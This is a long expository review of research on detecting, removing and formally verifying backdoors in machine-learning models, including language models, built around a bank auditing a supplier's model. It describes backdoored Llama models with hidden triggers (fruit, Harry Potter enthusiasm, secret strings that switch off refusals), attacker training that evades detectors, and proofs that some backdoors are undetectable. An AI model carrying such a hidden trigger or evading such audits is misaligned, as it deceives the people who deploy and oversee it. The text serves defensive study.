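A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The researchers' most successful method was to search for a steering vector that makes the model give the suspicious reply to harmless prompts, and then try to interpret that vector. For this they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features and can label each one, for example as "fruit". If the vector consists largely of fruit features, the trigger probably has something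 to do with fruit.

This worked on three simple backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One model gave a fixed refusal whenever the user mentioned fruit. Another model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports, and the method found both parts. For the third, one researcher made the model and another, who knew only the reply, searched for the trigger. The features suggested astrology and divine guidance, and after testing some prompts he identified the trigger as a combination of astrology and prophetic language.

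The method failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with a peanut allergy should not eat bananas. The researchers knew that the model sometimes warned people about bananas, and they found steering vectors that produced the warning, but the features of those vectors had nothing to do with peanuts. The method also failed on an unmodified Llama model. When the researchers started from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the names of the moons of Mars, it did not lead them back to Mars.

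Qin and colleagues suggest that the simple backdoors may have been unusually easy, because the replies were fixed strings and were related to the trigger ("I won't answer because I don't like fruit"). But a simpler method worked on the fruit model when they used only the words "I won't answer". Methods that did not require knowing the reply failed on the easiest of the three models. They regard the work as a proof of concept and have stopped pursuing it.

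### Comparing the suspect with a model trained to imitate it

Haselhorst and colleagues need to know neither the behaviour nor the trigger. Their method, activation-matched fine-tuning, takes a public model that they trust and trains it to imitate the suspect:

1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations in every layer.
2. Fine-tune the trusted model until its activations on the same prompts are as close as possible to the suspect's.
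3. Run both models on a wide range of new prompts and measure how much their activations still differ.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger. The trusted model therefore learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but has no opportunity to learn the hidden one. On prompts related to the trigger, the two models should still differ. One way to measure the difference on a prompt x is

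> s(x) = sum over layers of [1 − cos(h₁(x), h₂(x))]

where h₁ and h₂ are the activations of the two models at the end of the prompt. The cosine is 1 if the activations point in exactly the same direction, so a higher score means a greater difference.

Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten new prompts, with one theme per group. On the Harry Potter model, a group about the books ranked first by total distance between the activations. Measured by cosine, it scored about six standard deviations above the average. These prompts did not set off the backdoor, which required obsessive enthusiasm rather than just interest. An auditor can therefore learn roughly what the trigger is about without finding it. In another model, the backdoor required the user to claim a federal government job and ask about policy. Groups related to either condition alone scored highly.

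In tests on eight backdoored models, four of them made by other researchers, the groups related to the backdoor always ranked much higher than they would have by chance. The signal was weaker for the censorship of political topics in two Chinese models, and in one of them no relevant group ranked in the top ten.

Triggers that have no meaning are hard to find with this method. Two of the models dropped their safeguards when a prompt ended in a secret string of characters. Requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks scored highly, which suggested tampering with how the models refuse requests, but nothing in the ranking led to the string. The trusted model was also not a direct ancestor of the suspects, and models with separate safety training will differ on such requests even if nobody has tampered with them.

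The choice of trusted model matters in other cases too. When Haselhorst and colleagues replaced a trusted model from the suspect's family with one from a different family, the relevant groups mostly dropped out of the top ten. If Snoogle built a model from scratch, the bank might have no close relative of it to use as the trusted model.

The results also depend on the choice of prompts. A language model wrote most of the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers added a few they knew were close to a trigger. They argue that any large collection would include similar prompts, which is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter but less so for a bank's internal product codes. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

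The output is a ranking, so some groups will rank highest even if the model is clean. A person has to decide whether those groups indicate an implanted behaviour, so the method has no measured miss rate or false-alarm rate. It also can't find a behaviour that has no trigger. If a model favoured one supplier in all its answers, the trusted model would learn to do the same from the ordinary prompts, and the difference between the two models would vanish.

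Haselhorst and colleagues tested how the method would fare against an attacker who knew about it, but only on the Harry Potter model. Training designed to evade detection moved the group about the books from 1st place to 31st, but the backdoor then worked only 48% of the time. Stronger measures moved the group to 86th place, and the backdoor worked 13% of the time. They conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. But a backdoor that works about half the time is still useful to many attackers, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss the one in 31st place.

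### What a negative scan permits one to say

Suppose the bank runs Microsoft's scanner on a language model from Snoogle and it finds nothing. How much safer the model is depends on how often the scanner misses a backdoor (m) and how often it raises a false alarm (f). After a negative result,

> odds of a backdoor = earlier odds × m / (1 − f)

In the main test the scanner missed 5 of 41 models, so m is about 12%, and it raised no false alarms. If the bank initially thought that one in ten models from suppliers like Snoogle had a backdoor, a clean scan lowers the odds from 1:9 to about 1:74. The probability of a backdoor is then 1.3%, which is a real improvement for a scan that needs few resources.

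But the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are both uncertain. With 5 misses in 41 trials, the true miss rate could be as high as 24% at 95% confidence, and the probability of a backdoor would then be 2.6%. The false-alarm rate could be around 20%, even though none of the 13 clean models raised an alarm. A false-alarm rate that high would have little effect on a negative result, but it would matter a great deal if the scanner flagged the model and the bank wanted to accuse Snoogle.

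The 41 models all had the same trigger and the same reply, so they are not a random sample of the backdoors that the bank might encounter, although these calculations treat them as one. Nobody has measured the miss rate for a trigger with a meaning, or for a behaviour that varies from prompt to prompt. It could be close to 100%, in which case the negative scan would be almost no evidence that the bank's model is free of such backdoors.

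BAIT and the main version of Microsoft's scanner both rely on a backdoor producing a fixed reply, so both are likely to miss one that doesn't. Running a second scanner therefore helps less than it would if their misses were independent, in which case two scanners that each missed 12% of backdoors would both miss only about 1.5%.

The measured rate is even less useful when the attacker knows the detector. Microsoft has published its method, so Snoogle could scan its own model before delivery and keep changing it until it passed. If every dishonest supplier did this, all backdoored models would pass, and the probability of a backdoor would remain at 10% after a negative result. If only half of them did, a negative result would lower the probability to 5.9%, still more than four times the figure calculated from the measured rate.

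A scan is more informative if the supplier is honest and the poison came from somebody else. A person who plants harmful documents on the web, hoping Snoogle will collect them, can't run the scanner on the finished model and try again. They can practise on similar models, but they don't know what other data or later training Snoogle will use.

Haselhorst and colleagues warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence", and the bank should claim no more than that in its records. It could record that a particular version of the scanner found no trigger in a particular file, and that in tests with one trigger and one reply that version had missed 5 of 41 backdoored models. The bank could not call this a certificate, because the scan does not establish what the model will do on any input the scanner did not try.

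## Proved limits on detection, and removal without detection

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient detector, present or future, can tell certain backdoored models from models without a backdoor. Their proofs rest on the kind of assumption that also underlies modern cryptography. After a negative scan, the bank therefore can't count on a better scanner to find such a backdoor.

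### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two training procedures. Train, the honest one the bank ordered, returns a classifier h, while Backdoor returns a backdoored classifier h̃ and its secret key. Both procedures use random numbers, so each can produce many different models. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient detector A,

> | Pr[A flags h] − Pr[A flags h̃] | is negligible

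The probability for h is the detector's false-positive rate, and the probability for h̃ is the share of backdoored models it catches. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of honest models therefore catches almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones. The same holds at every threshold, so its ROC-AUC is almost exactly 0.5.

"Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of the security parameter n, which works like the length of a cryptographic key. An efficient detector's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A negligible quantity shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

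A backdoor can be undetectable to detectors with black-box access or, which is a much stronger property, to detectors with white-box access.

### Why a working detector would break cryptography

The black-box theorem covers every training procedure, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a code attached to a message. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the code, but anyone can check it. Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

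Goldwasser and colleagues show that any model has a backdoored version that differs from it only on inputs that nobody can find without forging a digital signature. A black-box detector has access only to a model's outputs, so it can tell the two models apart only by submitting one of those inputs. A forger could then run the detector and extract a forged signature from its queries, so black-box detection is infeasible if forgery is.

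In this case, white-box access might let the bank notice from the model's structure that something was wrong, but no efficient method, including trigger inversion, could find an input on which the model misbehaves. The bank could reject the model but would have no doctored application to show a court. Even if it caught several fraudsters, their doctored applications would not help it produce another. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

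The white-box theorems are stronger but cover only two simple kinds of network. Both have one hidden layer whose weights are random numbers that training never changes:

> h(x) = sign( w₁ψ₁(x) + … + wₘψₘ(x) )

Each ψ is a random feature of the input, and training sets only the weights w. The features are cosines in one kind of network and, in the other, ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. The dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers, and detection remains infeasible even if the detector also sees those numbers and the training data.

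Anyone with a working detector for these networks could use it to tell whether a list of numbers is truly random or contains a faint hidden pattern. They would run the honest training procedure with the list and apply the detector to the resulting model. For the cosine networks, earlier work in cryptography had shown that anyone who can recognise the pattern can also solve certain lattice problems on a quantum computer. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problems are to estimate the length of its shortest vector or to find a full set of short ones. The theorem assumes that at least one of these problems is hard even for quantum computers, an assumption that also underlies much of the cryptography designed to withstand quantum attacks.

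For the ReLU networks, the assumption is that sparse PCA is hard. This is the problem of detecting that seemingly random data vary slightly more than expected in one direction that involves only a few coordinates. The belief that it is hard rests on a conjecture that it is hard to find a group of people who all know each other hidden in a large random social network.

These white-box backdoors are easier to replicate. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that, with the cosine networks, anyone who has seen a single backdoored input can activate the backdoor on any other input. They leave open whether a natural training method can have a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

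### The consequence for certifying robustness

A classifier is robust if no small change to an input changes its answer. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in a training procedure that always returns perfectly robust classifiers, then there are classifiers that look exactly like the ones it returns, but for every input, some small change reverses the answer.

This limits any program that certifies robustness by examining a model. Let C be an efficient program of this kind. If C is sound, it never certifies h̃, so

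> Pr[C certifies h] = Pr[C certifies h] − Pr[C certifies h̃], which is negligible

C therefore certifies almost none of the honest models that the procedure produces, even though all of them are robust. A program that certified 90% of the honest models would also certify about 90% of the backdoored ones. A more robust training method does not help if it also has an undetectable backdoor. The cosine theorem, for example, holds even when the procedure that sets the final weights is designed to resist adversarial examples.

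### Detecting every backdoor and certifying some models

A detector of every backdoor must classify any submitted model correctly, whereas a sound verifier has to be right only about the models it approves. The verifier can therefore reject some clean models without putting the buyer at risk.

The bank could therefore require Snoogle to use a training method whose models are easy to verify, and reject any other model. It would reject many honestly trained models, but an honest supplier who knew the rule in advance could build one that passed. The theorems do not rule this out, because they concern verifying models from a training method for which an undetectable backdoor exists.

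These results also assume that the verifier sees only the model (and, for the white-box theorems, the data and random numbers). An honest supplier may be able to provide a proof that a dishonest one cannot. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a proof that the supplier ran the agreed training with genuine random numbers. This suits a supplier who provides only computing power, but they warn that it is much harder to apply when the supplier also provides expertise and chooses how to train the model.

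The theorems describe how difficulty grows with n, but they don't set a minimum amount of computation for checking a particular model. The input must have more bits than n, so a model with very short inputs can contain such a backdoor only for small n. If the inputs are short enough, the bank can try every one.

### How far the theorems reach

Most networks in use are not random-feature models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proofs need a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, but nobody can write down the distribution of a pretrained model's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept because practical training starts from random weights but then changes them. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* extended undetectability to arbitrary networks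 in 2024, but it requires a method of scrambling programs that is still impractical.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) removes the restriction to one layer and covers a large class of deep feedforward networks, in which data pass through many layers in one direction. The honest and backdoored models are close in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two training procedures' probabilities of producing a model from any given set. Even a detector with unlimited computing power would therefore do little better than chance.

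Their result involves a different kind of misbehaviour, though. The key lets its holder find, for any input, a distant input with an unusually similar output. For the loan classifier, that would be a very different application with nearly the same score. This would help a fraudster only if a customer could plausibly submit the distant application. This proof also uses cryptography, to show that nobody without the key can find such pairs efficiently.

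None of this shows that real attackers use such backdoors. They need more control than many attackers have, according to Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Kaneko considers an attacker whose only channel is the labels of poisoned training examples, and asks whether the rule that decides which inputs are triggers could be impossible for a defender to recover. If ordinary training can teach the model the rule from m labelled examples, then that training is itself a way of learning the rule. A defender with m such examples can run it too:

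> recovered rule(x) = B(Train(S), x)

S is the defender's set of labelled examples, and B checks whether the backdoor fires on x. A rule that is too hard to learn therefore can't get into the model through labels. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack's success and the defender's rose together when the secret rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when the rule was built to be cryptographically hard.

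The bank cannot use this as a detector because it would need representative examples of triggers, and it has none. Kaneko states that recovering the rule is a separate task from detecting a backdoor or finding a first trigger. Recovering the rule also adds less than it seems to, because a defender who can recognise the malicious output can tell whether an input is a trigger by running the model. The result is more useful for judging which attackers the bank should worry about. Known cryptographic backdoors require control of the random numbers or the weights, which Snoogle has but an outsider who mislabels some loan records does not.

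### A game about one input at a time

Even if nobody can tell whether a model contains a backdoor, a monitor might be able to tell when an input activates one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game concerns a class of yes-or-no functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

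1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which. The defender sees the function's full description and can run it on other random inputs.

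The class is defendable if some strategy wins with high probability whatever the attacker does.

Without the random choice in step 2, the attacker could win using functions that return "yes" for exactly one input. If the attacker knew x* from the start, they could choose an honest function that returns "yes" only for x*, and a backdoored one that returns "yes" only for some other random input. In both cases, the defender would see a function that returns "yes" for one input, together with an unrelated input, and could only guess. Drawing the trigger x* after the attacker has fixed f prevents this.

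The condition fits a case where Snoogle makes a secret exception for a customer who happens to come along. It fits Snoogle's original plan less well, because a supplier who can design the trigger will not pick an ordinary application at random.

### Which functions the defender can protect

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the answer depends on the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible combination of answers. With a VC dimension of d, the best achievable probability of winning is

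> max( ½, 1 − Θ(dε) )

where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor. The winning strategy resembles the voting defence against poisoned data. The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them and predicts the answer on the input in question. Because the backdoor affects so few inputs, the sample will probably contain none of them. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the suspect function.

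Christiano and colleagues give a proof sketch that puts the chance of failure at no more than about 15dε, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, this limit is about 1.5%. If a large network had a VC dimension of a billion, the same limit would hold only for backdoors that affected at most one input in a trillion. The general strategy also takes exponential time.

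An efficient defence exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, assuming one-way functions and secure program obfuscation. An efficient defender who won this game noticeably more than half the time would break one of those assumptions. Neural networks can implement such circuits, so the same limit applies to sufficiently general networks. In the example behind this proof, a defender who knew the secret number used to build the function could easily spot the trigger. This suggests that records of how a model was made can help a defender who could not find the trigger from the model alone.

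Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and outputs the value at the leaf it reaches. If inputs are uniformly random, each test halves the number that continue down a given path. The defence counts the tests applied to the suspicious input and flags it if there are too many.

Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and the defender rejects any input that needs more than 20 questions. At most 1,000/2²¹ of random inputs go that deep, so the false alarm rate is below 0.05%. Suppose also that the trigger reaches a leaf after j questions in the honest tree and k in the backdoored one. The trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger, and at least one input in 2^(j+k) does. A backdoor that affects at most one input in 2⁴¹, or about two trillion, therefore needs j + k to be at least 41. The trigger is a random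 input, so j is almost certainly 20 or less. In that case k is at least 21, and the defender rejects the trigger.

This check uses how the tree computes its answer and needs no other inputs. It is difficult to extend to other functions. Looking for combinations of internal values that almost never occur on random inputs can fail. For example, Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula that differs from its honest version on a single input, although every component receives every possible combination of values on at least one in eight random inputs. They found no natural class of functions that is efficiently defendable but known to be hard to learn.

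### Smoothing a trigger away

A buyer who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to stop it working. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse randomized smoothing with the noise added to the input instead of the training data. The defender averages the model's scores over many noisy copies:

> g(x) = average of h(x + t)

Here t is random noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, and scores run from −1 to 1. As before, the noise blurs small differences, so two inputs x and y that are close together get similar averages. The theorem gives two bounds:

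> |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ (e√2 / σ) · distance between x and y

> average error of g ≤ average error of h + 2Lσ√d

L is the fastest rate at which the true score can change with distance, and d is the number of coordinates in the input. The bound on the change in score needs no assumption about the model, so it holds even if Snoogle built h maliciously. The bound on the error requires the true scores to vary smoothly and the inputs to be uniformly distributed over some region.

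The defender needs an upper limit on the size of the trigger to choose σ. In the earlier example, the trigger has size 2.5 and the input has 10,000 numbers. To keep such a change from moving the score by more than 0.25, the theorem requires σ to be about 38. If L is 0.001, the bound on the added error is then 7.7, which guarantees nothing about accuracy because the largest possible error is 2. The smoothed model may still work well, and the bank can measure its accuracy on test data. However, an attacker who knows σ can design a backdoor that uses a larger change.

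Smoothing also doesn't stop some backdoors that work without a small change to the input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out that a malicious trainer can corrupt the answers on a chosen input and on everything near it. If Snoogle had secretly listed a particular customer for approval, all the noisy copies of that customer's application could be approved too.

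### Asking the model about something else

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this problem by never relying on the model's answers near the suspicious input. They adapt a technique from the 1980s for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 10, keeping only the last digit, and errs on a random 15% of inputs. To add 3 and 4, a user can pick a random number such as 6 and ask the program for 3 + 6 and 4 − 6, which should give 9 and 8. The user then asks it to add those answers, which should give 7. Each of the three calls fails about 15% of the time, so the result is right in at least about 55% of attempts. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

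Suppose a model scores loan applications, and the correct score is close to a linear formula, which multiplies each of the applicant's details by a fixed number and adds up the results. The defender picks two random applications that lie on a straight line with the real one. If they are 3 and 5 units away on the same side and the model scores them 60 and 70, the score rises by 5 per unit and the real application should score 45. The defender repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median result. Each application in a pair, considered alone, is random, and Snoogle could have corrupted the model's scores on only a few such applications without making it fail an ordinary accuracy test.

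The defender specifies in advance, without reference to the suspect model, what a clean model for the task would look like. The guarantee is that the corrected answers will be essentially those of the clean model, whatever accurate model Snoogle delivers. The bank does not have to trust Snoogle, because it can test the delivered model's accuracy. It only has to assume that the true relationship between applications and scores has a suitable form.

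That is a large assumption, and the linear method also requires applications to be spread uniformly over a convex region, which real ones are not. The method also magnifies errors. With twenty numbers per application, the original model must be within 0.025 points of the clean score on most applications for the corrected score to be within 10 points of it. Snoogle can still choose where in that range the corrected score falls. A refined version removes any systematic bias if the errors in the true scores are harmless random noise, but it needs some correctly labelled records. For polynomial formulas, the magnification grows very quickly with the degree.

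For functions of yes-or-no inputs, the paper has another method, which produces a whole new model. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether the number of yeses among certain inputs is odd or even. If all the non-zero weights in the true function are large enough, any sufficiently accurate model must give substantial weight to the same parities, even if Snoogle built it maliciously. The defender queries Snoogle's model to find out which parities matter, then discards the model and estimates the weights of those parities from trusted data. The new model uses only the list of parities from Snoogle's model, which any sufficiently accurate model would have provided.

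This method covers shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the inputs. With 1,000 inputs and a tree about ten questions deep, learning the tree from scratch by a standard method could take around 10³⁰ steps, while the number of steps the defender needs grows only polynomially. But the method requires that the suspect model err on no more than about one input in a million, ignoring constant factors.

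These methods would save little for the bank's twenty-number classifier. If the correct score were linear, a few dozen reliable records might be enough to fit a new formula without Snoogle. The methods are more useful where labelled data are scarce or learning is slow, provided the true function is still simple. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models. They also show that no such method can work for every population.

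Here the attacker may choose any input but does not control the population or the true answers. These assumptions are almost the reverse of those in Christiano and colleagues' game, where the attacker chooses the distribution and the honest function but not the trigger.

### Confirming that a backdoor is gone

A more familiar remedy is to train the delivered model further on clean data to destroy the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can fail. For every network, there is another that computes the same function, has one more layer and is at most a constant factor larger, but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A bank that tried to retrain such a network would notice that its weights had not changed. Fine-tuning does change the weights of an ordinary network, but that does not show that it has removed the backdoor.

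Reese and colleagues similarly concluded from TrojAI that complete removal could not be confirmed. Someone who knows a trigger can measure its attack success rate before and after a repair, but a low rate afterwards does not rule out another trigger or a working variation of the same one. The bank usually does not know any trigger, so it cannot make even this comparison.

The undetectability theorems explain part of the difficulty. A test that approved repaired models and rejected those that still had a backdoor would itself be a detector, and for some backdoors no efficient detector exists. The methods in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* do not need such a test, because their guarantee comes from how the defender computes the new answers, not from inspecting the result.

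Even if a repair cuts the attack success rate from 99% to 1%, a fraudster who submits 100 doctored applications still has a 63% chance of at least one approval, assuming the attempts are independent.

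## Formal verification of what a network computes

Formal verification tries to prove that a network never produces a forbidden output for any input in a set X. For example, a bank might try to prove that its classifier refuses every application in which the yearly repayments exceed the applicant's income. If the bank had this proof, a fraudster would gain nothing by repeatedly submitting such applications. A verifier reports that the property holds, that it fails (with a counterexample), or that the result is unknown.

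### Bounding the output of a small network

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes

> s = x₁ + x₂
>
> y = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)

As before, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The bank wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. It can't test every input, but it can calculate with ranges, a method called interval arithmetic:

1. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so s lies between 0 and 2, and so does ReLU(s).
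2. s − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(s − 1) lies between 0 and 1.
3. y is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. The true range of y is 0 to 1. The calculation treats the two units as independent, although both depend on s. For y to reach 2, s would have to be 2 in the first unit and no more than 1 in the second.

Splitting the problem into two cases removes the error. If s is at most 1, the second unit is inactive and outputs zero, so y = s, which lies between 0 and 1. If s is at least 1, the second unit is active and y = s − (s − 1) = 1. The network is linear in each case, so the bounds for each case are exact, and combining them gives the true range of y, 0 to 1.

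A verifier can sometimes avoid splitting by enclosing each unit between two straight lines instead of two numbers. Here ReLU(s − 1) is never above the line s/2, and never below the line a(s − 1) for any a between 0 and 1. The first unit is always active, so

> s − s/2 ≤ y ≤ s − a(s − 1)

The left side is never below 0. The right side can reach 2 if a = 0 but is exactly 1 if a = 1, so a good choice of line gives the exact range. Carrying such bounds from layer to layer is called bound propagation. In a large network, every unit that might be active or inactive adds some slack, which accumulates. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such methods can "make stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

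How easy a network is to verify depends on its structure as much as its function. For these inputs, 1 − ReLU(1 − s) always equals y, and plain interval arithmetic gives its exact range, 0 to 1. An honest supplier can therefore help by delivering a network that is easy to verify. The textbook describes theoretical results on replacing a network with a close approximation that interval arithmetic can analyse, but the replacement is likely to be exponentially large.

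### Branch and bound

Most networks need some splitting. Branch and bound organises it as follows:

1. Bound the output over the whole of X. If the bounds exclude every forbidden output, the proof is finished.
2. Otherwise, divide the problem in two, either by cutting the range of an input or by assuming that one unit is active in one half and inactive in the other.
3. Bound each part separately. Discard the parts for which the proof succeeds and divide the others again.
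4. Stop when no parts are left, when a search finds a counterexample, or when time runs out.

With n uncertain units there can be 2ⁿ cases, or about 10³⁰ for 100 units. Usually far fewer need checking, because many units are stable (always active or always inactive over X) and one bound can settle many cases at once. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools in the latest annual competition between verifiers combined branch and bound with bound propagation on graphics processors.

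A dishonest supplier could make a network harder to verify by rewriting it to compute the same function with fewer stable units. One of the competition's test sets came from a program that does this, and two tools still settled all 120 problems in the set by finding either a proof or a counterexample. If a supplier's network were too hard to verify, the bank would get the answer "unknown" and could reject the network.

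Katz and co-authors proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but finding one or proving that none exists can be as hard as solving any other problem whose solutions are quick to check. All known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

The reason is that a network can encode such a puzzle. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(c − a − b) is 0 unless the statement "a or b or not c" is false. A network with one such unit per statement, plus two per variable to exclude values between 0 and 1, can produce a certain output only if all the statements can be true together. The competition included 100 of these puzzles, with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all. Like the theorems on undetectable backdoors, NP-completeness rules out a method that works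 efficiently on every network, but it does not rule out a proof for a particular one. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete for this reason.

### How much the tools can settle

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track of the 2026 competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that participants in the previous year's competition had to fix their tools' settings before the final test sets became public. The table shows the winner's results on seven of the 2026 test sets.

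| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
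| Traffic signs, mostly binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The success rates do not carry over to networks in general, because the people who proposed the test sets chose which problems to include. For the transformers (the type of network behind most language models), they removed photographs for which they had found a counterexample and photographs that a simple method could verify.

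The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool settled every problem for the network with 138 million parameters, but each problem covered only limited changes to the pixels of one photograph. The proofs for the control problems covered every possible state, but the networks were tiny, with at most six inputs. Another test set covered the whole permitted range of inputs for networks with up to 67 million parameters, but those networks had only two inputs.

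A proof about one photograph still covers far more than testing could. For the transformers, each of the 3,072 colour values could rise or fall by up to 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, which allows about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ versions of the photograph. But a bright patch in the corner changes some values by much more than 1, so these proofs do not rule out such a trigger.

The bank's classifier is well within the range of sizes in the table. When researchers first tried the collision-avoidance problems, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The bank's proof about repayments is therefore a realistic goal, though twenty inputs that vary over their whole range are harder to handle than five.

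Suppliers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six image classifiers trained this way. The best of those designed to withstand changes of 2 on the 255-point scale was 85% accurate on small photographs in ten categories, and α,β-CROWN certified the correct answer for 60%. Those designed for changes of 8 were about 57% accurate, with about 35% certified. Even with this training, 2,994 of 60,000 verification attempts reached the limit of 1,000 seconds without an answer.

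### Checking the verifier

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. In the competition's main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect result, though most of the errors were invalid counterexamples from a single tool, caused by a late programming mistake. An invalid counterexample is fairly harmless, since anyone can run the network on it and see that it fails. A false proof is more dangerous and harder to catch, because the competition penalises one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

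A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in the transformer set, while the next best tool reported proofs for 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. ACT may have a better method, but it gave ten incorrect results on other test sets, and the transformer set's developers warn that it may not expose unsound tools.

Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, placed second overall and gave no incorrect results in the main track. Few buyers could check a program like this line by line, but they would not need to if it produced a proof that a small, separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Until verifiers provide them, the bank has to trust the verifier or run several independent ones.

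### Proving that no patch works

The competition's image problems mostly ask whether small changes to one photograph can alter the answer. A backdoor is different, because the same trigger works on many inputs. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, turned this difference into a property that a verifier can check:

> No patch of a given size, placed at the same position on every image, makes the network assign a share θ or more of the images to class t.

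The property covers every pixel pattern that fits in the patch, at every position. At the time, the only other way they knew of to certify that a network had no backdoor was randomized smoothing during training, which greatly reduced accuracy.

Checking all the images together would take too long, so their method combines verification with sampling:

1. Draw K images at random.
2. For each position of the patch, use bound propagation to work out which pixel values could possibly make the network assign each image to class t.
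3. Ask a constraint solver whether any single patch meets the conditions for all K images. If none does at any position, the set is safe.
4. If the solver can't rule out a patch, search for a real one. If the search finds one, measure its success rate on the whole test set, and report a backdoor if the rate is at least θ.
5. Repeat with new sets until there is enough evidence for a conclusion.

If some patch works on at least a share θ of the images, it works on all K images in a random set with a probability of at least about θᴷ, so the share of safe sets can be no higher than about 1 − θᴷ. If the verifier proves that clearly more than this share of sets are safe, no such patch exists.

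Pham and Sun's example is a network that recognises handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of ten units each, or about 8,000 weights. They set θ to 0.9 and K to 5, so a backdoor would leave at most 41% of the sets safe. For the digit 0, the method reached its conclusion after 95 sets, which under their stopping rule means it proved all of them safe. The digit 2 took 188 sets, which implies that the method proved 133 safe, or 71%, still far above 41%, and could not prove the other 55 safe.

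The certificate could be wrong, because the images are a random sample. The chance of error is about 1% for each digit, so it could be as high as 10% for all ten together. More sampling would reduce it.

Pham and Sun tested several digit classifiers, verifying most of the clean ones and generating working triggers for the backdoored ones. They also found triggers with a fairly high success rate in some supposedly clean networks. These may be natural triggers, which Tao and colleagues found to be common.

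The choice of θ limits what the bank would learn from such a proof, since a patch that works on 80% of images can exist even if none works on 90%. Ruling out patches that work half the time, with sets of five, would require the verifier to prove more than 97% of the sets safe. Smaller sets make this harder, because some patch will often fool even a network without a backdoor on one or two images, but larger sets take longer to verify. The method also doesn't cover triggers that change from one image to the next, apart from some simple forms.

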